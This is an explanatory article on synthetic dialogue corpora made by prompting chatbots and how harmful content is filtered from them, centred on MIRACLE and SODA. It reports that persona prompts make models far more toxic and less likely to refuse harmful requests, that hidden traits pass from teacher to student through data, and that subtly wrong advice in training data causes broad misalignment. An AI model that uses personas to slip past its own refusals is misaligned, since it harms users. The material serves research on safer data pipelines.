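# Synthetic dialogue corpora generated by prompting a commercial chatbot, and how harmful content is filtered from them

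## How conversation data are made by prompting a chatbot, and why they are filtered

A synthetic dialogue corpus is a collection of conversations written by a language model, usually both sides of them, for training or testing other models. The model that writes the conversations is called the teacher, and a model trained on them is called the student. For example, ChatGPT might write ten thousand chats between a customer and a shop assistant, which a shop could use to train a small open model that runs on its own computers. Training a student on a teacher's outputs, so that it learns to answer as the teacher does, is called distillation. It is often done by fine-tuning, which means further training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning on a few thousand pharmacy conversations, for example, might turn a general chatbot into a pharmacy chatbot.

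Some of the best documented corpora were made with models that are now obsolete. In December 2022 Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022), in *SODA*, generated 1.5 million short social conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A year later Lu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *MIRACLE*, had ChatGPT write dialogues in which one speaker keeps to a single trait, such as pessimism. The method is still common. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026) write in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* that "[a]s of 2026, virtually all frontier LMs are trained on synthetic data." The quantities are also much larger than in the early work. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports over 8 trillion tokens (word pieces) of generated text for a single family of models, though most of that is rewritten web text and not conversation. Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*,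 reran SODA's recipe with openly available models to get 48,000 dialogues in German, Spanish, French and Italian.

### Why researchers generate conversations

Most everyday conversation is never recorded. When it is, as with text messages, privacy and the law rightly prevent researchers from using it, as Kim and colleagues point out. Medical conversations are even harder to obtain. For *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity*, Stolte and Fetzer (2026) wanted to train a model to fill in patient forms from German consultations about HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. This required transcripts paired with completed forms. Clinics cannot share such conversations, or even send them to an outside service for labelling, so Stolte and Fetzer used language models to generate 452 synthetic consultations.

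The older method was to pay people to write dialogues. In *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation*, Soudani, Petcu and colleagues (2024) describe crowdsourcing as slow, expensive and hard to adapt to a new subject or a less-resourced language. The human-written datasets that Kim and colleagues list for comparison each contain 7,000 to 25,000 dialogues.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a training example at about $1.30 if people make it and about one cent if a model generates it. Each example is a short conversation with two candidate replies and a verdict on which is better. The human price is an estimate based on what one earlier project paid its crowdworkers. The paper then compares models trained on equal dollar amounts of each kind of data. On general helpfulness, generated data matched or beat human data at every budget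 from $100 to $1,000. Human data overtook it only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models trained. On summarization, human data never overtook generated data. However, adding more generated data stopped helping after the first few hundred dollars, probably because all of it came from one small model.

Generated conversation is also tidier than natural speech. Bunzeck and Padovani compared child-adult conversations written by GPT-4 with transcripts of real ones. Fragments such as hesitations and broken-off sentences made up 31 to 46% of natural utterances and under 5% of generated ones, except where GPT-4 was imitating two-year-olds. This difference matters a good deal for research on how children learn to speak, but probably less for a student that will answer typed questions.

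### From seed to student

The survey by Soudani and colleagues reduces the many published pipelines to three common steps: preparing an input, turning it into utterances, and filtering the result. In practice there are a few more steps, and the consultation corpus is a convenient example of them.

Each dialogue begins with a seed, the topic, question or fact around which the teacher model builds it. Stolte and Fetzer's seed is a completed patient form made up by one model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), with entries such as two partners in the last three months, condom use "sometimes", and a partner's HIV status not discussed. A program checks that the form contains only permitted fields and values before accepting it.

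The seed goes into an instruction template, a fixed prompt with slots. The fixed part tells the teacher to bring up everything on the form and to leave out whatever the form marks as not discussed. The slots change each time: the reason for the visit, how much the patient knows about health, the setting, a Berlin accent, and one of five doctors and one of eight patients with their own manner of speaking. This variation is needed because a teacher that gets the same prompt repeatedly returns much the same conversation. Stolte and Fetzer measured how varied the dialogues were by converting each one into a vector and roughly counting the independent directions in which the vectors spread out. The figure was 23.3 with the full set of slots and 9.2 without it.

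Next, a script sends the filled template to the teacher, here GPT-5-mini, which returns a whole conversation for less than a cent. Other pipelines generate one turn at a time, using two copies of a model that reply to each other, each with its own speaker description. A parser then splits the returned text into turns and assigns each to a speaker. If the speaker labels are missing, the dialogue is usually lost.

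A quality filter removes examples that are broken, dull or off topic. Some filters apply simple rules about length and repetition, and others use a second model as a judge. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, describes a judge that scored every answer from one to five on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. The developers kept only answers that scored five on all of them. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's toolkit for building synthetic data pipelines, also keeps the rejected items and the checks they failed, so that a designer can see what is going wrong.

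The safety filter may be a toxicity classifier, a model that scores text for insults, threats, hate or similar content, or a guard model, a language model trained to judge text against a written list of harms. Safety filtering is a modest part of the literature. For open-domain chat, the survey lists toxic and dangerous content under "Noise & Lexical Filtering", along with unfinished conversations and ones with too many speakers.

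People then read a sample. In Multi-SFT, two annotators graded 50 entries per dataset and language, and rated about 95% of the Italian dialogues as good. A sample of 50 is enough to show what a typical dialogue looks like, but it can easily miss rare ones. If one dialogue in a thousand is harmful, a random sample of 50 has about a 95% chance of containing none.

Stolte and Fetzer published their dialogues but withheld the audio of 28 scripts that people had acted out, because the speakers had not agreed to its distribution. A student model with eight billion parameters filled in 64.8% of form fields correctly when fine-tuned on the varied dialogues, compared with 57.5% when fine-tuned on dialogues from a plain prompt.

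### How to measure a filter

An automatic filter usually gives each text a score and discards those above a chosen threshold. SODA discarded conversations that scored above 0.5 for violence, hate or sexual content. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a study of real chatbot use, counted a message as toxic if it scored 0.1 or higher on a different classifier. The two scales are not comparable, but on any one classifier, a lower threshold flags more harmful text and also more harmless text.

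Suppose 50 of 1,000 dialogues are harmful, and a filter flags 60 dialogues, 40 of which are harmful.

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful: 40 of 60, or 67%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter flags: 20 of 950, about 2%.

A filter's precision depends heavily on how common the harm is. Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful dialogues and wrongly flags about 2.1% of harmless ones. If only 100 of 100,000 dialogues are harmful, it catches 80 of them but also flags about 2,100 harmless ones, so its precision is below 4%. Harmful content tends to be similarly rare in generated corpora. When Zhao and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation classifier over Alpaca, a set of 52,000 model-written instructions and answers, it flagged 0.01% of the instructions and 0.02%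 of the answers, compared with 6.05% of real users' messages in WildChat. The low rates for Alpaca are reassuring only about the kinds of harm the classifier is designed to detect.

### Four kinds of unwanted content

**Toxic language**, such as slurs, threats and abuse, is the most visible kind of harmful content. The teacher model's training data contain plenty of it, and a seed about a feud or an assault can lead the model to produce it, as can the instruction. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) reports that telling ChatGPT to speak exactly like a given persona made its output up to six times more toxic than the default. This is a problem for corpus builders because personas are one of their main ways to make dialogue less repetitive.

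A toxicity classifier can miss harmful advice or attitudes expressed in polite language, because the wording itself isn't toxic. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of several fields, and for each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtle ones had more technical detail and were harder to spot, and they did slightly more damage to the models fine-tuned on them. The damage can extend well beyond the subject of the training data. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education gave misaligned answers to a broad set of questions more than 40% of the time.

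The instruction in the GPT-4o experiment was to give bad answers. A corpus builder can also get bad answers without requesting them, if the seed contains a false premise, the teacher's training data contain errors, or the teacher tends to agree with whatever the user proposes. Harmful attitudes are harder to define. MIRACLE's template deliberately includes a request for pessimism, and the makers have to decide whether a gloomy reply to someone in trouble counts as harmful before they can filter for it.

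**Personal information** means details that identify or expose a real person. It can enter a corpus from the teacher's training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) documents 46 memorised passages from the early model GPT-2 that contain people's names and 32 that contain contact details such as phone numbers. The researchers were looking for such passages, but *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that models also repeat internet text word for word under ordinary prompts, with three to ten times more overlap in expository writing than in creative writing. If that carries over to dialogue, a corpus of explanations is more likely to contain copied text than one of small talk.

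Private information can also enter the data through the seed text. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) presents a method that takes private texts in which people mention their own circumstances and writes one artificial counterpart for each. The method includes differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence the output. Some such protection is needed because an artificial text can leak information about its source even when nobody can trace it to one record. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) makes this point about models fine-tuned on private data. Output filters also cannot undo the exposure that occurs when prompts and seed snippets leave the user's own systems, which Greco and colleagues note may happen as soon as the pipeline calls a hosted model.

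**Traits of the teacher that no single text displays**, the strangest of the four, come from dispositions that training or a hidden instruction gave the teacher. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a trait, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained a student on them. The student acquired the trait. Nature Asia's press summary of the experiments, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that students of teachers with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite over 60% of the time, against 12% for students of a teacher without one. Reading the dataset line by line would not have revealed the trait, because the dataset never mentioned the favourite animals or trees. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model, or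 base models matched in behaviour, so it does not apply to the many corpora whose students come from another model family.

### Generated dialogues and logs of real users

Model developers also train on logs, which are records of real people talking to a chatbot. The chatbot's turns are machine-written, like the dialogues in SODA, but the users' turns are their own words.

For WildChat, the standard example, Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in return for the right to publish the chats, and collected about a million conversations from some 200,000 IP addresses. Users had to accept two separate consent notices. The team then used software to remove names, phone numbers and email addresses, and scrambled the IP addresses. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) recounts that later researchers still found sensitive details in the data, and that the team had to clean it again.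 Consent was weaker for ShareGPT, a collection of chats that people shared through a browser extension. Its users may not have expected the public to see their chats, according to *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), but the collection became a popular source of fine-tuning data.

Conversation logs can also reveal personal information after identifiers are removed. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, gathered complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. They then removed every message flagged as openly stating details such as the writer's age, gender or religion, and asked a language model to infer such details from the rest. The model identified the user's country with an F1 score of 0.86 and gender with a score of 0.76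 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

An invented patient has no privacy to protect, but a detail that looks invented may belong to a real person, either because the teacher model memorized it from its training data or because it was in the seed. Some corpora raise the privacy questions of both real and generated conversations. *DialogueForge* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the first message of a real user's chat as the seed and has models write the rest.

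## MIRACLE: personality dialogues written to templates and screened in three ways

Lu and colleagues built their corpus to train a chatbot whose personality a developer can adjust. Earlier systems mostly described a speaker through facts such as age, job and home town, which give a model little idea of whether the speaker is cheerful or gloomy. Lu and colleagues instead divided personality into three attributes, each with two possible values, which they call aspects:

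- language style: lyrical or plain
- attitude: optimistic or pessimistic
- mental characteristics: critical or emotional

"Critical" means analytical here. The prompt describes someone who reasons logically and weighs ideas before forming an opinion. A personality combines one aspect from each attribute, which gives eight personalities, one of which is plain, pessimistic and emotional. The student model, also called MIRACLE, converts a conversation into a vector, moves the vector towards regions that match the chosen aspects, and turns the result into a reply.

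Lu and colleagues found few existing datasets that suited this plan. Most covered a single attribute, such as politeness or formality, and some were noisy. The researchers therefore had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) write the conversations. Each training dialogue displays only one aspect, so the student learns pessimism from one set of dialogues and plain speech from another. The researchers generated dialogues with combined aspects only for testing, because each additional two-way attribute doubles the number of combinations.

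### The template, slot by slot

The template opens with an instruction for ChatGPT to forget any earlier instructions. It then describes a conversation between PersonA, who asks questions over many turns, and PersonB, who answers them. Only PersonB has a prescribed personality. PersonA stands in for the chatbot's user and PersonB for the chatbot, so the pessimism appears in the lines the student learns to produce.

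The template has six slots. Lu and colleagues print only one completed prompt, for a test speaker who is plain, pessimistic and critical at once. Keeping only its pessimistic phrases shows roughly what a training prompt for a pessimistic speaker looks like. The printed prompt omits the example exchange, so the last two fillings below are only illustrations.

| Slot | What it controls | Filling for a pessimistic speaker |
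|---|---|---|
| First aspect description | How PersonB answers | In a "pessimistic and negative" manner |
| Second aspect description | Who PersonB is | Someone who sees the world "through a lens of gloom and despair" |
| Third aspect description | What kind of dialogue to write | "Pessimistic" |
| Seed topic | What the two people discuss | Owning a yacht and renting it out |
| Example question | The form of PersonA's lines | Such as whether PersonB is looking forward to summer |
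| Example answer | The form and tone of PersonB's lines | Such as that summer ends before anyone can enjoy it |

MIRACLE varies the wording of the aspect descriptions, using adjectives, adverbs and longer character sketches, so that ChatGPT will express each aspect in more than one way.

The seed topics come from PersonaChat, a 2018 dataset for which crowdworkers wrote short first-person descriptions of imaginary people, such as a minivan driver, a librarian and a death metal fan. Because the people are imaginary, the seeds are unlikely to add anyone's private details to the corpus. But a few describe people in difficult situations, including one in a juvenile detention center. The template doesn't specify whose situation the seed describes, so ChatGPT can assign it to either speaker. In one printed test dialogue, the user is in detention and asks how to turn their life around. In another,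 the user asks PersonB what detention is like. PersonB is optimistic with the user who asks for help, but the template also allows a pessimistic PersonB.

After the slots come six requirements:

1. PersonA's questions are one or two sentences long, with at most 30 words.
2. PersonB's answers have fewer than 60 words and two sentences.
3. PersonB asks no questions.
4. The conversation has at least four turns.
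5. The verbs vary from turn to turn.
6. The conversation meets ethical requirements, is harmless, fair and impartial, and avoids toxic content.

The ban on questions keeps the two roles apart, which is convenient for training, but it has a safety drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. Someone replying to a person in distress would normally ask what had happened, or whether they were safe. PersonB can't ask questions, so a student model trained on these dialogues gets no examples of this.

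### Quality filters and corpus size

Lu and colleagues collected about 2,000 training dialogues and 200 validation dialogues for each aspect, or roughly 12,000 and 1,200 altogether. (Developers hold validation data back from training and use them to check the model.) The cleaning then went as follows:

1. Simple rules removed sentences of fewer than five words and answers containing a question mark.
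2. People read a small subset and removed dialogues in which the aspect was too weak.
3. The team trained a classifier for each attribute on this subset and used it to score the whole corpus.
4. They discarded dialogues with low scores, and people removed any remaining poor ones.

The authors found two rounds of human checking sufficient.

This procedure favors dialogues that express a trait strongly. If PersonB grumbles mildly about mooring fees, the dialogue may score too low to be kept, while one in which PersonB says it is futile to own anything should pass easily. That is reasonable when the goal is to teach a small model the difference between pessimism and optimism, but the pessimistic dialogues that remain are probably gloomier on average than the full set ChatGPT wrote.

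The cleaned corpus has these sizes:

| Attribute | Training dialogues | Training turns | Validation dialogues | Validation turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language style | 3,155 | 17,640 | 168 | 868 |
| Attitude | 2,473 | 12,939 | 141 | 659 |
| Mental characteristics | 2,647 | 11,743 | 168 | 566 |
| Total | 8,275 | 42,322 | 477 | 2,093 |

The two sets together contain about 44,400 turns. If the initial figure of 12,000 training dialogues is roughly right, the filters together removed about 31% of them. The share removed was highest for attitude dialogues, at 38%. Lu and colleagues don't give separate figures for optimistic and pessimistic dialogues, so it's unclear which lost more.

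These numbers don't match the training sample that MIRACLE reports, which is 11,000 randomly drawn turns per aspect, or 132,000 utterances in total. That total is correct for six aspects, with a question and an answer in each turn. But the corpus has only 42,322 training turns, about 7,000 per aspect.

The intended figure may be 11,000 turns per attribute, since the smallest attribute has 11,743, but that would give only 66,000 utterances. The sample may include some turns more than once. It may also have been drawn from the dialogues before cleaning, which would have been about the right size, since 12,000 dialogues at the cleaned corpus's average of 5.1 turns make about 61,000 turns. That would matter for safety, because the student would have learned from text that the filters were supposed to remove.

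### The ethical instruction in the prompt

Lu and colleagues' Ethics Statement lists three safeguards against harmful content: an ethical instruction in the prompt, a toxicity classifier and human review.

The harmlessness instruction is the sixth requirement in the template. It's the only safeguard that can prevent harmful text from being written, and it adds almost nothing to the cost. The prompt doesn't define words such as "harmlessness", so the instruction relies on ChatGPT's existing training to interpret them. The prompt contains three requests for pessimism and one for harmlessness, and ChatGPT has to determine whether a despairing answer to a lonely person would be harmful.

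MIRACLE has no comparison set generated without the ethical instruction, so the instruction's effect is unknown. Testing it would have taken little work. People could have compared a few hundred dialogues generated with the instruction to a few hundred generated without it from the same seeds.

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* offers some indirect evidence from the same model, gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers gave the model 90 personas and asked each to talk about various groups, countries and professions. They sampled five answers per question and recorded the highest toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1. These highest scores averaged 0.17 when the request was for "something" about the subject, 0.28 when it was for something bad, and 0.13 when it was for something good. So the wording of a request affects toxicity, but asking for something good reduced it only slightly. A request to be ethical might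 have a larger or smaller effect.

### The toxicity classifier

The second safeguard is what Lu and colleagues call a detoxification classifier. They built it from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT converts text into vectors that capture some of its meaning, but doesn't write replies. Developers turn it into a classifier by adding a small layer, or "head", that converts a text's vector into a score for each category.

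The training examples came from the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a competition run by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. The dataset contains about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters marked which comments were toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful towards a group.

In the simplest version of such a classifier, the head produces two numbers for each comment, *a* for toxic and *b* for harmless. A function called softmax converts them into a probability that the comment is toxic:

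p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If *a* is 2 and *b* is −1, the probability is about 0.95. The training program then calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the human raters' label. If the raters called the comment toxic, the penalty is about 0.05. If they called it harmless, the penalty is about 3. The program adjusts the weights throughout BERT and the head to reduce the penalty, then moves on to more comments.

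Lu and colleagues trained the classifier for 25 passes through the data, using a learning rate of 5e-5, which controls the size of each adjustment. That rate is ordinary, but BERT's developers recommended only two to four passes for this kind of training. So many passes can make a classifier overconfident, with most of its scores close to 0 or 1. Lu and colleagues then removed dialogues with high toxicity scores.

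MIRACLE doesn't report the threshold, how many dialogues the classifier removed, or how Jigsaw's six labels were reduced to one score. It's also unclear whether the classifier scored whole dialogues or individual turns. This could matter because one nasty line may have little effect on the score of an otherwise pleasant conversation.

Lu and colleagues report no test of the toxicity classifier either, though they did test the classifiers they used to measure personality. For each aspect, people checked the predictions on 100 randomly chosen validation sentences. The accuracy was 96% for language style, 97.5% for attitude and 94% for mental characteristics. They could have checked toxicity predictions in much the same way, but a random sample might have contained hardly any toxic sentences. They would have needed to include some sentences that the classifier scored highly, and ideally some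 deliberately difficult ones.

Good results on Jigsaw's own data would not have shown that the filter works on ChatGPT's answers, because the objectionable ones usually lack the insults and obscenities found in angry Wikipedia comments.

### Human review of the validation data

As the third safeguard, three "well-educated annotators" removed unethical content, sensitive information and anything that raised privacy concerns. According to the Ethics Statement, they reviewed the validation data. The paper reports no similar review of the training data, which make up about 95% of the corpus. People read some training dialogues during the quality checks, but they were looking for weak examples of an aspect.

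This leaves the training data with little protection against private information. The toxicity classifier doesn't detect names or addresses, and the ethical instruction doesn't cover privacy. Because the seeds are invented and the topics are everyday ones, the main remaining risk is that ChatGPT repeated private details it had memorized, and that risk is probably small.

The annotators may have been quite strict. Only 477 of roughly 1,200 validation dialogues remain, a loss of 60%, compared with 31% for the training set. If the other filters removed the same share from both sets, the annotators must have removed about 350 dialogues, possibly for ethical reasons or because the dialogues were poor. If one in ten of these removals was for ethical reasons, and unethical dialogues were equally common in the training set, it would still contain about 350 that the annotators would have rejected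 as unethical.

### A gloomy answer and a toxicity score

An example from the test data shows how hard it is to decide what these safeguards should remove. PersonB is plain, pessimistic and emotional, and the seed is "I like to make time stop." The user asks whether it would be nice to live in one moment forever, and PersonB replies with remarks about pain and death. The user then asks whether PersonB believes in positive thinking and the possibility of a better future. ChatGPT begins its answer with "Positive thinking is just another way of deluding ourselves" and goes on to call the world dark and terrible.

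Lu and colleagues use this as the reference answer and compare other models' answers with it. The prompt for the test data included the ethical instruction, so the instruction evidently didn't make ChatGPT soften its reply. It is unclear whether the toxicity classifier or the annotators also checked the test data.

A toxicity classifier would probably have accepted the answer anyway. Jigsaw's raters were looking for insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on groups, and the answer contains none of these. A word such as "terrible" might raise the score slightly, but a threshold low enough to catch this answer would also remove many harmless complaints about the weather.

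Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured negativity and toxicity separately in *Exploring the Impact of Personality Traits on LLM Bias and Toxicity*. They gave three models different personality descriptions and had them continue 1,199 text fragments that tend to provoke toxic language. When GPT-4o-mini had a highly emotional personality, the share of continuations with a negative tone rose from 15.2% to 23.5%, while the average toxicity score fell from 13.2 to 9.6 out of 100. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 showed the same pattern. The results show that text can become more negative while a classifier rates it as less toxic, although high emotionality is not quite the same as pessimism.

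Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with flattery. Personalities low in honesty and humility produced extravagant compliments, which scored as very positive and slightly less toxic than the default. They point out that insincere agreement can lead people to make bad decisions.

The same limitation affects whole conversations. *They are uncultured* (2024) used language models to write conversations involving race and caste, then looked for covert harms expressed without profanity or extreme language. On Perspective, Google's toxicity scoring service, most conversations scored below 0.3, the recommended threshold for human review. Their Detoxify scores were close to zero, which is particularly relevant here because Detoxify is a set of open classifiers trained on Jigsaw's data. MIRACLE's classifier might have performed somewhat differently, but there is little reason to expect it to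 catch what Detoxify missed.

### Can a speaker be both gloomy and harmless?

Pessimism is often harmless. In another test dialogue, for example, PersonB says a minivan was slow, handled badly and was embarrassing to drive. A warning that a plan will probably fail can be useful. Even the answer about positive thinking might be acceptable in a philosophical argument or a novel.

The danger of a pessimistic answer depends mainly on who hears it and what they might do next. If a teenager in detention asks whether life can improve, answering "no" could discourage them from seeking help. In this case the instruction to be pessimistic conflicts with the instruction to be harmless, unless ChatGPT is pessimistic about something less important. The template leaves that decision to ChatGPT in every dialogue.

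ChatGPT mostly followed the personality instruction. The attitude classifier recognized the requested attitude in 90.4% of the test answers. If half of those answers were supposed to be pessimistic, the classifier recognized at least four in five of the pessimistic ones, even if all its errors were among them.

Experiments with newer models suggest one reason for this. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Other language models scored how faithfully they did so. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. In villains, models had the most trouble portraying hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. Yi and colleagues conclude that models struggle with behavior that conflicts directly with their training to be honest and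 helpful, rather than with negativity in general.

A sincere pessimist doesn't need to deceive anyone, so safety training may do little to stop a model from playing one. Safety training may also change a role without making it safer. When one model played two scheming rulers, it turned their subtle contest into a shouting match. A toxicity classifier might well detect the shouting, but would be less likely to detect successful manipulation.

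The student models also learned to be pessimistic. Asked the same question about positive thinking, MIRACLE replied that even the best days make little difference. LMEDR, an existing dialogue system trained for comparison, called positive thinking a fantasy and the future bleak. The developers wanted such replies when they selected a pessimistic personality. The replies would be much less welcome from a general assistant trained on the pessimistic dialogues without any label marking them as examples of a particular personality.

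One partial solution is to check the combination of seed and aspect before generating a dialogue. Because the template has separate slots for them, a script could easily exclude pairs such as juvenile detention and pessimism. A guard model could then check for answers that discourage vulnerable people, which is closer to the concern than checking for insults. Neither method would catch everything, since a user can mention being suicidal in an ordinary conversation about yachts.

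### How personas affect safety

How abusive a model becomes depends heavily on its persona. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* gives an average toxicity score of 0.11 for gpt-3.5-turbo without a persona, 0.06 when it played "a good person" and 0.62 when it played "a bad person". The share of requests for toxic remarks that the model answered instead of refusing rose from 13% without a persona to 96% with the "bad person" persona.

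These results come from an early model under unfavorable conditions. The researchers mostly asked for something bad about each subject and counted the most toxic of five answers. By contrast, MIRACLE's PersonA asks ordinary questions, and a pessimist isn't necessarily a bad person. Even so, when the researchers neutrally asked for "something", more than 8% of the answers scored above 0.5.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that certain combinations of persona and social group increased toxicity more than 40-fold over a model's default. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 personality descriptions with about 380 harmful requests, ranging from malware to dangerous medical advice, and used a guard model to judge the answers.

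One of their results is especially relevant to MIRACLE, because Lu and colleagues associate its pessimistic aspect with neuroticism, the tendency to experience distress. Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of the harmful requests with a neutral personality, 31.3% with a highly neurotic one, 41.4% with a careless one, and 2.7% with a kind and cooperative one. The neurotic description contained no request for harmful behavior, so apparently a model can become less likely to refuse when it takes on a personality that seems to have little to do with safety.

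The effect also appeared in larger, newer models. On average across the personalities, Gemma-3-27B gave unsafe answers 31.6% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 28.9%. Every request in the experiment was harmful, so these figures don't predict how much of an ordinary dialogue corpus will be unsafe. They matter most when a seed or an unexpected question leads the conversation towards something dangerous.

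Adding examples of harmless conversation can reduce unsafe answers. When Li and colleagues included five exchanges in which the neurotic speaker discussed everyday matters, Llama's rate of unsafe answers fell from 31.3% to 7.0%. Gemma's average across personalities fell from 31.6% to 2.8%, but Qwen3.5-27B's fell only from 28.9% to 23.0%. Lu and colleagues also included an example exchange in MIRACLE's training template, to improve quality. It may have made the dialogues safer too, though one exchange would probably have less effect than five, and the effect would depend heavily on the example.

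### The case for adjustable personality

Lu and colleagues argue that people naturally attribute human traits to machines, and that a chatbot with a personality can be more engaging and earn more trust. They acknowledge that text generation carries risks but believe that controlling personality can also reduce harm. For example, a developer could make a chatbot critical but not emotional, or polite instead of rude.

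Wang and colleagues' results give this argument some support. A highly agreeable personality reduced GPT-4o-mini's average toxicity score from 13.2 to 6.4, and a disagreeable one increased it to 33.0. A developer who can adjust agreeableness can therefore easily make a model less abusive, but can also make it more abusive. A friendlier chatbot also isn't necessarily more truthful.

Including pessimistic dialogues in the corpus also makes sense. A student model can't learn to distinguish optimism from pessimism if it is trained only on optimistic dialogues, and a writer may legitimately want a gloomy character. Removing every bleak answer would defeat the purpose of the attitude attribute. Bad advice is more dangerous, though, when users trust the chatbot more. If a personality encourages users to confide in a chatbot, its developers need to know how it will answer a desperate user, but MIRACLE's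 published evaluations measure only personality and writing quality.

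## SODA: 1.5 million social dialogues and two safety filters

Unlike MIRACLE's prompt, SODA's prompts, written a year earlier, include no request for ethical content, so the corpus depends on filters to remove harmful dialogues. Kim and colleagues wanted conversations about as many everyday social situations as possible. When they asked GPT-3.5 only for a long conversation between two people, human judges found the results less specific and less interesting than dialogues built around a seed. Kim and colleagues therefore gave every dialogue its own seed.

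### From a commonsense fact to a conversation

The seeds come from a commonsense knowledge graph, a large collection of simple facts about what people do, want and feel. Each fact is a triple: an event (the head), a related event or state (the tail), and the relation between them. Kim and colleagues illustrate the method with a triple about reaching a goal:

1. The head is "PersonX moves a step closer to the goal" and the tail is "to take the first step". The relation, "xNeed", means that PersonX had to do the second thing before the first.
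2. A template turns the triple into plain sentences and replaces PersonX with a common American first name: "Madeleine took the first step. Madeleine moves a step closer to the goal."
3. GPT-3.5 rewrites this as a short narrative, in which a coach encourages Madeleine. The prompt asks for only two or three sentences, because longer narratives tended to wander away from the original fact.
4. GPT-3.5 completes an unfinished sentence about a conversation between Madeleine and someone else, and supplies "her coach".
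5. GPT-3.5 receives the narrative and the start of a transcript, and writes the whole conversation. Madeleine worries that she isn't improving fast enough, and the coach reassures her.

The teacher model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI sold access to before it released ChatGPT. Each dialogue cost about two cents, so the first 2.2 million would have cost roughly $44,000.

Many seeds describe less happy events than Madeleine's. SODA uses six of the graph's relation types, and for four of them "anger" is among the ten most common keywords in the narratives. A triple about a theft or an illness goes through the same five steps.

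### How 2.2 million dialogues became 1.5 million

| Reason for removal | Share removed |
|---|---|
| Repetition, missing speaker labels and similar errors | 6.3% |
| Fewer than four turns or more than twenty | 5.7% |
| More than two speakers | 11.3% |
| A non-human speaker, such as a dog or a broomstick | 5.6% |
| Canary: the situation needs intervention | 4.3% |
| Rewire API: a score above 0.5 for violence, hate or sexual content | About 1% |
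| The event in the seed is missing from the dialogue | About 5% |

These filters left 1,486,896 dialogues, or 68.9% of the original set. (The listed shares imply a slightly smaller corpus, about 67% of the original if each is a share of the dialogues that reached that step.) The rule against a third speaker removed more than twice as many dialogues as the two safety filters combined.

### A classifier of situations

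The Rewire API was a web service that scored text for toxic content. Canary works differently, and comes from an earlier project by several of the same researchers. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *ProsocialDialog*, collected 58,137 conversations in which one speaker says something troubling and the other tries to steer them towards better behavior. Three crowdworkers then read each conversation up to a given point and chose one of three labels for the troubling speaker's situation:

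- **Casual** covers ordinary talk, polite disagreement and admissions of error.
- **Needs caution** covers rude, biased, unethical or somewhat dangerous behavior that is not an emergency.
- **Needs intervention** covers situations that call for another human being and not just a chatbot's reply, such as medical problems, suicidal thoughts, threats of violence, serious crimes and fires.

A single vote for intervention decided the label, because missing an emergency could have terrible consequences. If nobody voted for intervention, the number of votes for caution determined whether the final label was "casual" or one of three degrees of caution.

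Canary is a fine-tuned version of T5, a Google model that turns one text into another. The researchers started with a T5 model already trained on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. They trained it further to read a conversation and write a label, followed by any relevant "rules of thumb", such as that it is wrong to pull a fire alarm when there is no fire. They also added ordinary conversations to the training data. Canary chose the right label 77.1% of the time on ProsocialDialog's test set, compared with 72.8% for a BERT classifier. The 77.1% covers all five labels, so some of the errors are between neighboring degrees of caution, and the figure doesn't show what share of emergencies Canary detects.

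One speaker in ProsocialDialog says, "I'm not going to get treatment for my sick child." Like the gloomy answers in MIRACLE, this sentence contains no abusive words for a toxicity classifier to detect. Canary is much more likely to detect the danger because it learned from people who had considered the situation and what should happen next.

Canary is less well suited to deciding what to delete. It was designed to detect when a chatbot should hand a conversation over to a person, but most SODA dialogues are between two imaginary people, with no chatbot involved. Canary might well remove a dialogue in which a daughter phones her father about a broken wrist, because it concerns a medical problem. The researchers acknowledge that Canary sometimes flags casual conversations. Even if it wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless dialogues as needing intervention, these would make up nearly half of everything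 it removed from SODA.

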